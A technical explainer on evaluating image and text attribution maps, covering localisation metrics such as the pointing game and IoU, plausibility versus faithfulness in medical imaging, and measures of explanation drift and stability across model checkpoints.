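The *pointing game* uses only the highest-scoring pixel of a map. If that pixel lies inside the annotated region, the map scores a hit, and the share of hits over many images is the hit rate. The *energy-based pointing game* uses the whole map and gives the share of the total positive score that falls inside the region. *Relevance mass accuracy* is the same fraction under another name, and Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, lists a third name for it, attribution localisation. *Relevance rank accuracy* counts pixels instead of adding up scores. If the region has $K$ pixels, it is the share of the map's top $K$ pixels that lie inside. With $M$ for the region, $S_p$ for the score of pixel $p$ and $T_K$ for the top $K$ pixels:

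$$\mathrm{mass} = \frac{\sum_{p\in M} S_p}{\sum_{p} S_p}, \qquad \mathrm{rank} = \frac{|T_K \cap M|}{K}, \quad K = |M|$$

The fifth metric is IoU, which needs a cut-off to decide which pixels count as highlighted.

Here are two maps of the same tiny image. The target is the four central pixels, in bold, and the scores in each map add up to 30.

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}6&0&0&6\\0&\mathbf{9}&\mathbf{1}&0\\0&\mathbf{1}&\mathbf{1}&0\\6&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}7&0&0&0\\0&\mathbf{6}&\mathbf{6}&0\\0&\mathbf{6}&\mathbf{5}&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

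| Metric | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Energy-based pointing game, or relevance mass accuracy | 12/30 = 0.40 | 23/30 = 0.77 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| IoU, with the top four pixels highlighted | 1/7 = 0.14 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Map A is better by the pointing game and worse by everything else. A high hit rate requires only one well-placed pixel per image. High mass accuracy requires that little of the score falls outside the target, though nearly all of it could sit on a single target pixel. Only rank accuracy and IoU require the map to cover the target. (When the number of highlighted pixels equals the size of the target, IoU is $r/(2-r)$, where $r$ is the rank accuracy, so the two metrics always rank maps in the same order. With other cut-offs they can differ.)

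Small changes to a formula can also change which maps score well. *SL-CBM* (2026) divides the overlap by the highlighted area alone, to stop large highlighted regions from inflating the score. A map whose only highlighted pixel is inside the target would then get a perfect score.

The conflict between maps A and B also occurs in practice. *READ* (2026) compared explainers for video models on 300 clips. One of them, MambaLRP, placed its top pixel inside the annotated boxes more often, but the paper's own method placed a larger share of its positive score inside them. This pattern held for all three sizes of the model.

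### What a useless map can score

On the 4-by-4 image, a pixel chosen at random hits the target a quarter of the time, and a uniform map has a mass accuracy of 0.25. Chance scores can be much higher on real datasets. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) used the pointing game on ImageNet photographs, counting a hit when the top pixel fell inside the tightest box around the object. Because the objects fill so much of the frame and the boxes also include some background, a random point would have scored 0.61, so a hit rate of 0.65 on that test is barely better than guessing.

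Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated images and included two control maps, one highlighting edges and the other the centre of the frame. Among the methods that returned a map for all 200 frames, the edge map had the highest hit rate (0.650) and the centre map the second highest (0.560). The methods ranked differently on faithfulness, and one explainer that beat the controls on that measure overlapped with the annotated regions less than a random map did.

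Medical images have similar regularities. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) asked general-purpose models to name the grid cell of a chest X-ray where a given condition was most visible. The heart is near the middle of most chest X-rays, so a fixed guess works well for an enlarged heart. GPT-4 consistently chose central cells for this condition and was right 89.1% of the time. GPT-5 varied its answers more from patient to patient and scored 72.0%, although it did better than GPT-4 on average across nine conditions.

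Small targets cause the opposite problem, because a coarse map such as Grad-CAM's may be unable to hit them. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold for this problem at about four cells of the explained layer's grid. Adding maps from finer layers raised the hit rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects tested, but brought little benefit for targets above the threshold. A low score on small tumours may therefore reflect the choice of layer more than the model's behaviour.

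### The annotation marks the tumour, and the model may use something else

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness using the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information printed in the background of the scan. A heatmap that highlights the printed text has low plausibility because it scores badly against an outline of the tumour, but it is faithful because it correctly shows how the flawed classifier works.

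If the top-left pixel of the 4-by-4 image is the printed text and the model uses only that pixel, a perfectly faithful map puts all 30 points there and scores zero on all five metrics. A program that ignores the model and spreads 30 points evenly over the four central pixels of every image gets a perfect score on all five. Akhtar makes the broader point that an explainer biased towards the foreground will score well however the model behaves, and Sarpong and Commey note that even an explanation with a perfect IoU can be unfaithful.

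Researchers still mix up the two properties. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU alongside deletion and insertion tests as measures of fidelity, a common synonym for faithfulness.

For an audit, it makes sense to test an explanation's fidelity first and then treat poor localisation as a possible finding about the model. Lago and colleagues instead recommend measuring consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and requiring an explanation to pass all three before doctors assess its usefulness. They also say that plausibility and fidelity should be evaluated separately. An auditor who followed their sequence strictly would reject the heatmap of the printed text at the second step, before testing its fidelity, and would lose the best evidence that the classifier was broken.

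### Chest X-rays since 2022

The best-known comparison with human experts is a 2022 study by Adriel Saporta and colleagues, who tested seven saliency methods on ten common findings in chest X-rays. All seven consistently did worse than radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*, and the researchers concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same images as a human benchmark. Gosai and colleagues give the study's hit rates for nine of the findings, with the three benchmark radiologists averaging 80.1% and Grad-CAM 59.9%. Choosing cells at random from an 8-by-8 grid would have scored about 11.9%, so Grad-CAM did much better than chance but was still wrong about two times in five.

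The choice of cases affects these figures. Saporta and colleagues measured overlap only where the model had correctly reported a finding. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) also included false positives and missed findings, which are the cases that matter most to an auditor looking for errors.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two newer models on the same set of Stanford X-rays. Across 520 findings, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, against 0.888 for radiologists. The radiologists' figure is higher than in 2022, but the 2022 averages cover a different mix of findings, so the increase doesn't mean that radiologists improved. Hit rates also varied widely around the averages. For the convolutional network, the rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts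 at the hospital that supplied the training data, and 0.053 for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays from Hanoi.

They mainly wanted to know whether a badly placed map indicates that a prediction is wrong. For each map they computed its *enrichment*, the share of the attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. A uniform map has an enrichment of 1. Enrichment corrects for the size of the region, but it measures only whether the map falls on the chest, not whether it highlights the disease.

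Enrichment was a poor warning signal for errors. Chapagai and colleagues measured how well it separated the convolutional network's correct reports of disease from its false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Enrichment scored 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi, while the network's margin over its decision threshold scored 0.646 and 0.685. Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence improved the detector by at most 0.011 at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the convolutional network worse. Once confidence was taken into account, maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany errors at the training hospital but less likely to in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one hospital would be wrong at the other.

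The maps depended on the model. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the last layer of each network, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones. For some networks, the dependence is too close for the map to provide an independent check on the class score. A network that ends by averaging its feature maps over all positions computes its class score from the same weighted maps that make up the class activation map, so the activation map is only a spatial breakdown of the score.

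Saliency maps can closely match a radiologist's outline on some tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* found a mean IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 CT images. The few misses were mostly on nodules that were smaller than 3 mm or had low contrast. These metrics don't measure whether the model would have given the same answer without the tumour.

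### Training a model to give better maps

If developers know that reviewers will look at saliency maps, they can train a model to produce better ones. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied one such method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), on brain MRI scans. The method adds a second objective to ordinary classification training. For each scan in a batch, it works as follows:

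1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the class the model currently predicts.
2. Crop and flip the map in some random way.
3. Crop and flip the scan in the same way, and compute a new map for the same class.
4. Reward the model if the two maps agree, and penalise it if the first map looks like the maps of other scans in the batch.

Written out, the loss for scan $x_i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_i(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{j}\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_j(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\bigr)}$$

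where $g_i$ produces the map, $T_i$ is the random crop and flip, $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar maps from dissimilar ones. The objective never uses the tumour outlines. It rewards maps that move with the image, wherever in the image they happen to fall.

The dataset has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour. Akter and colleagues trained the same network with and without CGC on five splits of the data, keeping each patient's slices together, and averaged the results.

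| Measure | Better if | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | higher | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion curve | higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion curve | lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions | higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localisation improved on both metrics for all three tumour types. Faithfulness improved on one test, worsened on another and stayed the same on the third. Akter and colleagues therefore do not treat the better localisation as a sign of better faithfulness. Their main reason is that the localisation metrics measure agreement with an outline of the tumour, while a classifier can use evidence both inside and outside it. This is a practical concern for this dataset, because earlier research had shown that the tumour type in these scans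 can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the slice chosen for inclusion.

The pituitary tumours show that a low localisation score can have more than one explanation. Both models classified these tumours with more than 94% accuracy, yet the hit rate was below 13%. The network may classify them from the surrounding anatomy, but coarse maps may also be part of the reason, because Grad-CAM on this network gives a grid of only 12 by 12 cells for an image 384 pixels wide.

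The study doesn't show that faithfulness stayed the same either. The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, which is less than their standard deviations across the five splits (0.06 to 0.07). An equal rise in both scores would be expected if the CGC model kept its confidence better on damaged images, regardless of the maps. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single training seed and didn't measure whether CGC made the maps more consistent under cropping and flipping, which was its purpose. They recommend that anyone who trains a model for a particular property of its explanations measure that property directly.

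### Birds, captions and three seeds

A model's maps can also move onto the object even when nobody trains the model to do this. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with the birds outlined and points marking parts such as the beak and tail. They tuned one copy of a vision transformer to classify the birds and another to help write captions that described the bird's appearance but not its species or the background. They then trained both copies further on classification, and repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

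Final accuracy was similar, at 85.7% for the first copy and 84.7% for the caption-tuned one. The share of the saliency score on the background, which is 1 minus the relevance mass accuracy, fell from 0.685 to 0.614 with one explainer and from 0.612 to 0.564 with another. With either explainer, more than half of the score was still outside the bird. Attribution also moved closer to the marked parts. The direction was the same for all three seeds, and the background share also fell on a dataset of cats and dogs. With a larger transformer and the second explainer, however, the background share fell by less than 0.01.

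Kibria and Lafond computed their very small p-values from 8,646 pairs of maps, counting each of the 2,882 test images once per seed. These p-values are ample evidence that these particular models differ, but they add little support for the claim that captions caused the difference. The number of independent training runs matters more for that claim, and there were three of each kind.

Kibria and Lafond describe the caption-tuned models as less reliant on the background. Akter and colleagues would object to that inference, because a lower background share is a property of the map, not necessarily of the model. The masking tests only partly support the inference. With the first explainer, caption tuning lowered the area under the confidence curve from 0.176 to 0.133 when the most salient patches were masked first, which is an improvement. But it also lowered the area from 0.772 to 0.705 when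 the least salient patches were masked first, where a lower value is worse. The caption-tuned models may just be more sensitive to missing patches of any kind. Replacing the backgrounds while leaving the birds unchanged would test background reliance more directly.

### Images with a planted answer

Researchers can build image datasets, like tabular ones, in which they know which features determine the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. If the scenes carry no information about which shape is present, a model that classifies the shapes accurately has to use the shapes themselves, and attribution elsewhere is probably an explainer error. *xaitimesynth* (2026) does the same for time series by adding a short, distinctive pattern to a background signal and recording its position.

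Relevance mass and relevance rank accuracy come from an older benchmark of this type, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), in which a model answers questions about computer-generated scenes. In one comparison on correctly answered questions, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, had a rank accuracy of 0.72, and Integrated Gradients had 0.53. When the comparison included only targets larger than 1,000 pixels, LRP had 0.73 and Integrated Gradients had 0.65, so excluding the smaller targets removed more than half of the gap.

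Even here, the model may not use exactly the planted region. A network might tell a triangle from a circle by a single corner. A faithful map would highlight only that corner, so it would have a poor IoU but score a hit in the pointing game and a high mass accuracy. Those two metrics are fairer than IoU when the designer knows only that the evidence lies somewhere inside the region.

As with tabular data, a trained model may have learned something other than the planted answer, so *XAI-Units* (2025) recommends testing explainers on handcrafted models, whose behaviour the designer has fixed. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) adds that some image benchmarks give one overall ranking of features instead of an answer for each image, or check the location of the attribution but not its size. An explainer that works on images of triangles may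 also fail on mammograms. Lago and colleagues narrowed that gap by using synthetic mammograms with lesions in known positions, but a lesion's position only marks where the model should find evidence, and the model may rely on something else.

A localisation score depends on both the explainer and the model, so it is informative about one only when the other is not in doubt. With a handcrafted model, or an accurate model on images where nothing outside the region could help, a low score counts against the explainer. On real scans, a low score can instead suggest a problem with the model if the explainer has already passed faithfulness tests on that model and its maps beat edge and centre controls elsewhere but repeatedly highlight areas outside the tumour. The auditor can check this by erasing whatever the maps highlight, such as printed patient information, and seeing whether the diagnosis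 changes.

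## How is explanation drift measured during training?

*Explanation drift* is the change in the explanation of a fixed input between two versions of a model. To measure it during training, an auditor chooses a fixed set of inputs, called a *probe set*, explains each input at every checkpoint, and compares the explanations using a measure such as rank correlation or IoU. Faithfulness and localisation scores from an earlier checkpoint don't measure drift, because they describe only that checkpoint, and a later one may give the same outputs for different reasons.

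The inputs must stay fixed because new data changes explanations too. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) applied a model, without retraining it, to four successive windows of newer data. The top five features' share of attribution fell from 0.18 to 0.17, and the effective number of features rose from 206 to 222. An auditor who compared the old model's explanations for last year's applicants with the new model's explanations for this year's would mix the effect of new data with the effect of training.

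### How much explanations vary when the model stays the same

The *noise floor* is the variation in explanations that appears even when the model is unchanged. Part of it comes from randomness in the explainer. SHAP and LIME both rely on sampling, and when Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice for one refused applicant, the two runs had no top-three feature in common. An auditor can measure this part by explaining each probe input several times (for example, 20) with the same checkpoint and computing the drift between runs. Drift between two checkpoints is evidence of a change in the model only if it clearly exceeds the drift between these repeated runs.

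Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM produce the same result every time, so repeated runs would put their noise floor at zero. That is too low, because imperceptible changes to the input can also change their scores. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, pointed out that random noise can greatly change the maps of similar images. Their method, MeTFA, works with any feature attribution method, testing whether a feature is significantly important and computing a confidence interval for its score. An auditor could compute these intervals for two checkpoints and look for features whose intervals don't overlap.

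The explainer's settings also affect measured drift. *TriGuard* (2025) computes Integrated Gradients twice for the same model and image, once with a black baseline and once with a blurred copy of the image, and calls the distance between the two maps an attribution drift score. Because the model is the same both times, this score measures the effect of the baseline rather than drift in the sense used here. But if a developer switches baselines between checkpoints, that effect will look like drift.

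### Stability under small changes to the input

(Some researchers use "stability" for another property. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if the prediction holds when a few more features join the ones it selected.)

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure that compares an input with slightly altered copies that keep the same predicted class. It is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input across those copies. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected that this assumes the model treats the copies alike. In their toy example, a small network puts a point and all its noisy copies in one class, but its internal representation of some copies resembles that of the other class. A good explanation should differ for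 those copies, but the 2018 measure would treat that difference as instability.

They therefore proposed three ratios with the same numerator. *Relative input stability* compares the percentage change in the explanation $e$ with the percentage change in the input:

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \rVert_p}{\max\bigl(\lVert (x-x')/x \rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

The maximum runs over copies $x'$ with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. *Relative representation stability* divides by the percentage change in the network's internal representation. *Relative output stability* divides by the change in the network's raw output scores, so it suits auditors who can't see inside the model. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

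Suppose that raising an applicant's income by 1% moves the loan scores from (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.39, 0.30, 0.20, 0.11). The score for income has changed by 2.5% and the score for loan size by 10%, so with straight-line distance RIS is 0.103/0.01, or about 10. If the score for loan size had gone from 0.01 to 0.02 instead, which is the same absolute change, RIS would be about 100, so features that hardly matter can dominate the result. RIS is also a maximum over the copies tested, and testing more copies can raise it but never lower it, so two RIS values are comparable only if they come from the same number of copies.

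Agarwal and colleagues sampled 100 test cases from each of three tabular datasets, made 50 noisy copies of each case, and included random attributions as a control. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output versions, by an average of 12.7%.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, extended this kind of test to changes that photographs undergo in practice. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, made it 50% brighter, added noise or compressed it heavily as a JPEG. If the model's top class changed, they discarded that pair of original and altered images, because a new prediction should have a new explanation. The 2018 and 2022 measures already had this condition, but Subramaniakuppusamy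 and Gajjar also report the *retention rate*, the share of pairs kept.

For the surviving pairs, the score is the average of three measures. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns in the two maps. Spearman correlation compares how the two maps rank the pixels, and is rescaled so that −1 becomes 0 and +1 stays 1. Jaccard overlap compares the top 100 values in each map. The results are for ImageNet, averaged over four network architectures. GradientSHAP is a version of SHAP that uses gradients.

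| Explainer | SSIM | Rescaled Spearman | Top-100 overlap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM had the highest combined score for all four architectures on all three datasets. The choice of explainer mattered more than the choice of architecture. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from its coarse 7-by-7 grid, which smooths out small disturbances when stretched over the whole image.

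The *null baseline* for the Spearman column, the similarity that unrelated explanations would reach by chance, is 0.5. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of only 0.21.

The retention rates raise a more serious problem. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* reports that between 70% and 73% of ImageNet predictions survived the noise, but fewer than 0.1% survived the shift, the brightening or the compression. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model that guessed at random would repeat its first answer about 0.1% of the time. A fault in the experiment seems more likely than trained networks being reduced to guessing by a brighter photograph. Low retention is less surprising on the other two datasets. The networks classified small CIFAR-10 images with output layers built for ImageNet's classes, and for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes,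 they used new output layers that had not been fine-tuned.

Some of the numbers also conflict. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that the smallest retained set has 553 pairs, but 0.1% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images is ten. The per-model scores in the supplement average 0.81 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, not 0.72, though the explainers rank in the same order.

If an image is rotated by 15 degrees, a faithful explanation map should rotate with it. The suite compares maps pixel by pixel, and the paper doesn't describe rotating them back first, so an explainer that tracks the object perfectly would get a lower score. This may explain much of the finding that geometric changes disturb explanations more than noise does.

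The noise results on ImageNet are the most reliable because most pairs were kept and the images weren't shifted. Depending on the architecture, the combined score ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for Grad-CAM, from 0.61 to 0.77 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.47 to 0.57 for LIME. Noise in the images alone could therefore explain a score of 0.65 between two checkpoints with Integrated Gradients, but the same score with Grad-CAM would be well below the range that noise produced.

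### Drift from one epoch to the next

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, measured drift while fine-tuning two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on two text-classification tasks. Training lasted five epochs, or passes through the training data. The method has four steps:

1. After each epoch, score every token (a word or part of a word) by multiplying its gradient by its input value.
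2. Take absolute values and divide by their total, so that the scores for each text add up to 1.
3. Compute one minus the Spearman correlation with the previous epoch's scores.
4. Average the result over a probe set $P$ of 500 validation texts.

$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\Bigl(1-\rho\bigl(\tilde E_t(x),\,\tilde E_{t-1}(x)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\tilde E_t(x)$ is the list of normalised scores for text $x$ after epoch $t$. For the loan model, whose top two features swapped places, the drift is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, the smallest nonzero value possible with four features. An average of 0.20 over a probe set could mean that every applicant's explanation had one such swap, or that one applicant in ten had a completely reversed ranking and the other nine had no change. The auditor should therefore look at the spread as well as the average.

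The *reasoning stabilization point* is the first epoch at which drift, averaged over that epoch and the next, is no higher than the median drift for the whole run. It was epoch 3 in every run, across both models, both tasks and three random seeds. Dhayalkar concludes that explanations settle early, while accuracy changes only slightly afterwards.

However, the rule itself produces this result. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If they fall steadily, their median is the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$, which is also the value the rule computes for epoch 3. Drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would therefore put the stabilization point at epoch 3, even though the explanations were still changing a great deal. Dhayalkar also describes the rule in words, as drift staying below the threshold for consecutive epochs, and that version gives epoch 4 for the same values. A threshold taken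 from the noise floor would be more informative than one taken from the run.

Dhayalkar then tested whether drift exposes a shortcut. In 80% of the training texts, the first token was a planted marker that matched the correct label. The validation texts had no markers. On 200 marked training texts, the share of attribution on the marker peaked near epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed high. For DistilBERT on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, peak accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 88.9% for a model trained without markers. A developer with only the contaminated data would have no such comparison and might well have accepted 84.6%.

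The attribution on the marker revealed the shortcut. The stabilization point was epoch 3 with and without the marker, so the explanations seemed to settle just as early in a model that relied on a planted cue. To measure the marker's share of the attribution, Dhayalkar had to know which token to watch. Auditors rarely know this, but they can list suspect words in advance, such as a hospital's name in a medical record or a postcode in a loan application, and track their share at each checkpoint.

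Dhayalkar also suggests that stopping training near the stabilization point could make models more robust on unfamiliar data, but didn't test this.

### The Explanation Reliability Index and the problem of units

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn drift into a score between 0 and 1. The version of their Explanation Reliability Index for changes in the model, ERI-M, averages the distance $d$ between explanations $E$ at $K$ successive checkpoints with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$:

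$$\Delta_M(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} d\bigl(E_{\theta_k}(x),\,E_{\theta_{k+1}}(x)\bigr), \qquad \text{ERI-M}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta_M(x)}$$

An index of 1 means no drift, and values near 0 are interpreted as instability or noise-like behaviour. The distance is commonly L1, the sum of the absolute differences. For the loan model, the distance is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, so the index is 1/(1 + 0.20), or 0.83. If the lender's software writes the same attributions as percentages, they are 40, 30, 20 and 10 before retraining, and 30, 40, 20 and 10 after. The distance is then 20 and the index is 1/(1 + 20), or 0.05, so the change of units alone makes a fairly reliable explanation look like noise. Spearman drift is 0.20 in both cases because it uses only the order of the attributions.

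Normalising the scores before measuring distance, as Dhayalkar does, fixes this. When the absolute scores in each explanation add up to 1, the L1 distance can't exceed 2, so the index can't fall below 0.33. A reader who expects noise to score near 0 would still misread the result. Normalising also hides changes in the overall size of the scores. If retraining doubled every score, the normalised explanation would show no drift. And if all the scores are close to zero, dividing by their total magnifies noise. It is safer to report the total and the distance alongside the index.

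Differences in scale may affect the published results too. Integrated Gradients had an ERI-M of 0.987 on CIFAR-10 images, while its reported drift of 0.68 on recordings of brain activity corresponds to an ERI-M of about 0.59. Sengupta and colleagues leave the images out of their main table because the drift values aren't directly comparable. They found that explainers kept nearly the same order under three different distance measures, which supports ranking explainers on one dataset but not using a fixed pass mark across datasets.

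They also prove a smoothness bound. Suppose that a change in the parameters can move the explanation by at most $L$ times the size of that change, and that no step between checkpoints is larger than $\Delta$. Each step then contributes at most $L\Delta$ to the drift, and so does the average:

$$\text{ERI-M}(x) \ge \frac{1}{1+L\Delta}$$

If $L$ is 2 and each step is at most 0.1, the index can't fall below 0.83. But an auditor rarely knows $L$, and for some explainers no finite value exists. For example, the network $f(x) = b - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-x)$, a version of the earlier one-input example with an adjustable parameter $b$, has slope 1 below $b$ and 0 above it. At $x=1$, moving $b$ from 0.999 to 1.001 changes the gradient from 0 to 1, and an even smaller step across 1 would do the same. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 changes only from 0.999 to 1. The bound can therefore hold for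 one explainer and fail for another on the same model.

A high index isn't enough, since a constant explainer scores a perfect 1, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. In their checkpoint experiments, random attributions drifted less than Integrated Gradients on two of three datasets (0.60 against 0.68, and 0.44 against 0.93). One drift value for SHAP is −0.29, but a distance can't be negative. MCIR, their own earlier explainer, has zero drift by construction.

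One proposed use of the index is choosing between equally accurate checkpoints. In a test on simulated electricity data, the index picked the same checkpoint that validation loss would have, so the test didn't show that the index improves the choice.

### Explainers that disagree about a single model

All these figures depend on the explainer, and different explainers often give conflicting results even for the same unchanged model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 (84%) said they had often seen explainers give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw scores from different explainers could not be compared.

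Krishna and colleagues used these answers to build six measures, which also work for comparing checkpoints. Four of them use the top $k$ features. These are the values for the loan explanation before and after retraining, with $k=2$.

| Measure | What it counts | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both explanations share | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 0 |
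| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen features | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same relative order | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explainers on tabular, text and image data. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on several cases. On news articles, most pairs ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, the result depended on whether the features were regions or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP over regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over pixels. Sampling noise is unlikely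 to be the main cause of the disagreement, because they ran the explainers that use sampling until the results settled or with far more samples than usual.

In a separate survey of about two dozen people, 86% of responses amounted to either an arbitrary rule for resolving the disagreement, such as picking a favourite explainer, or not knowing how to resolve it.

### Chest X-rays at epoch 8 and epoch 19

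If explainers give different results for the same model, they may also give different measures of how much it has changed. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Elangovan and Ting (2026) tested this on chest X-rays with five labels: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity.

In one study, researchers started with three networks already trained on ImageNet: DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3. For the first ten epochs, they froze the image-processing layers and trained only the final classification layer, then trained all the layers for the next ten. They compared the heatmaps from epoch 8 with those from epoch 19, using only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks had classified correctly at both epochs.

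Both of their explainers descend from Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight, computed with higher-order derivatives. Elangovan and Ting scaled the maps from 0 to 1 and measured drift in four ways:

- IoU of the regions scoring above 0.2, their main measure
- movement of the map's centre of mass, as a fraction of the image's diagonal
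- Pearson correlation between the two maps
- change in concentration, where a negative value means the later map is more spread out

| Explainer and network | IoU | Movement | Correlation | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.096 | 0.368 | −0.050 |
| LayerCAM, ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.101 | 0.403 | −0.136 |
| LayerCAM, InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.090 | 0.220 | −0.024 |
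| Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.100 | 0.345 | −0.049 |
| Grad-CAM++, ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.138 | 0.506 | −0.516 |
| Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.136 | 0.386 | +0.275 |

Measured by IoU, the most stable network is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody can call a model's explanations stable without naming the explainer.

In their table, ranking the three networks by correlation exactly reverses the ranking by IoU, under both explainers. ResNet50V2, which they describe as a universal failure, ranks first by correlation. The low cut-off of 0.2 may be part of the reason, because if most of an image scores above it, two maps will overlap heavily whatever their pattern. For example, two unrelated regions that each cover 85% of an image have an expected IoU of about 0.74. None of the tables gives a null baseline, so it is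 hard to tell how much of InceptionV3's IoU of 0.777 reflects real agreement.

The change of leader also depends on how the classes were averaged. The averages give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, which makes up 4.2% of the test images, counts for more than half of each average. These are the IoU values by class.

| Class | Weight | DenseNet201, LayerCAM | InceptionV3, LayerCAM | DenseNet201, Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3, Grad-CAM++ |
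|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

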